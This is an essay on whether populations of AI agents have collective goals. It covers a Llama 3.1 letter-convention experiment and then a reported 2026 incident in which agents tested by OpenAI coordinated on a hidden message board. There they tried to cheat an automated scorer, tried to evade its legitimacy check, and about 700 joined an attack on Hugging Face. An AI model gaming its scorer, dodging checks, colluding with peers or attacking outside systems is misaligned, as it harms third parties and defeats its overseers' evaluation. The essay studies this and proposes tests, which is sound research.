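| Matched on Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| Failed with Q, then matched on M | 100% | 0.4% | 50.2% |

Most of the bias toward M comes from agents that have failed with both letters. If their latest failure was with Q, they go back to M 85 per cent of the time, but if it was with M, they go back to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

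A simplified example shows how such a lean can spread. Suppose 50 of 100 agents play M and 50 play Q, and each remembers only its last game. Random pairing produces about 25 matching pairs and 25 mixed ones. If every agent keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch, the two agents in each mixed pair swap letters, and 50 agents still play M. Chance would eventually bring everyone to one letter, but each letter would be equally likely to win.

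Now suppose that a fifth of the agents that fail with M stick with it. In the first round, 25 agents fail with M, and five of them don't switch. M then has 55 agents, made up of 25 from the matching pairs, 25 that switched from Q and the five that stayed. If this happens in every round, M has about 60 agents after two rounds, 65 after three and 89 after ten. M will nearly always win, even though the agents' first choices were evenly split.

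"No individual bias" means only that an agent with an empty memory has no significant preference. The single agents in the table above do show a preference, but finding it requires giving an agent a history that it would normally acquire only by playing with others. The members' preferences do explain the result if we include what each member would do after every possible history, as a defender of the function view could argue. But this amounts to including the interaction in the description of the members.

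### Trying to change the group's letter

Ashery and colleagues ran something close to the behavioural test of whether a population has a goal or is only stuck. They started populations in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. When there were too few of these committed agents, the rest of the population didn't switch.

The share of committed agents required ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. Overturning M, the letter that tended to win from an even start, took more committed agents than overturning Q. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

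A population that reaches M both from an even start and from agreement on Q shows plasticity in McShea's sense. It resembles the torpedo more than the ball in the bowl, since its agents respond to what their partners do. I would count M as a very modest goal of that population. The population favours M even though its members start with no measurable preference, but the goal isn't about a new subject, because every agent already chooses between letters.

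The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and every population consisted of copies of one model that met at random. Newer models, mixed populations or agents in a realistic network may behave differently.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

A much larger group of more capable agents formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened.

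About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, and they tried to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check.

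The group had a goal by the behavioural definition. It kept working towards a passing score in several ways, and its members divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

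### A group's goal or many copies of one goal

Most of the evidence suggests that the members already shared the group's main goal. METR found that agents with impossible tasks were often trying to cheat before they discovered each other. Each wanted a passing score, and a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped them all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one internal research model was primarily responsible, so many of the agents were probably copies with the same training. On this reading, the group mainly added information and abilities that the members lacked alone.

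Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to run them.

However, the agents may have given up little by making these sacrifices. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. METR also reports that agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". If each agent wanted to pass its own task and, to a lesser extent, wanted the others to pass theirs, we would expect it to help when its own chances were poor, so we don't need to suppose that the group also had its own goal.

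The attack itself might be a better candidate. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned task. Each might have done the same alone, given the opportunity, or seeing hundreds of others take part might have weakened a limit that each would have kept on its own. The second possibility would be a real difference between the group and its members, but in what they were willing to do for a goal rather than in the goal itself.

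The figure of 90 per cent doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because METR's data cover only agents that used the message board. Those agents may have been unusually willing to break rules, and they were at most 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Even so, one of them decided not to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of METR's report.

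METR's figures are also less certain than their precision suggests. The investigators had six days to analyse an enormous amount of text, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What would settle it

The ant experiments suggest what is missing, which is the same agents facing the same task alone. METR couldn't run this comparison on the main model because it had no access to it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't query the model either. With access, and with simulated targets in place of real companies, researchers could try several versions of the test:

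- **No message board.** Give lone agents the same impossible tasks, with the same tools and the same opportunity to attack. If they attack about as often as the group's members did, the group didn't supply the willingness.
- **A recorded board.** Show a lone agent messages from agents that are no longer running. This resembles giving Llama 3.1 a history of games. If the agent attacks only after reading the messages, the willingness depends on what others have said, but not on a live group.
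- **Members with solvable tasks.** Add agents that can pass honestly. If they give up their own tasks to join the attack, the group can recruit members that didn't start with its goal.
- **A correction.** Tell the group truthfully that the scorer doesn't make the check it fears. If the attack was only a means to a passing score, it should stop. If it continued, it would have become a goal in its own right.

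The causal test for a collective agent requires the same kind of evidence, because a group passes only if describing it as a single agent still gives correct predictions after someone changes the group.

One disturbance did occur during the incident, when many runs ended on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. A group with a robust goal might have replaced its coordinators and carried on. But the group had also lost many ordinary members, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so even such a group might have given up.

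Researchers testing lone agents would also have to consider how the agents were trained. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. Citing a presentation by OpenAI, METR adds that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training rewarded agents for cooperating in this way, an agent tested alone might already be disposed to help its peers because it had learned to do so in a group. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a version of the same model that could not contact other agents during training.
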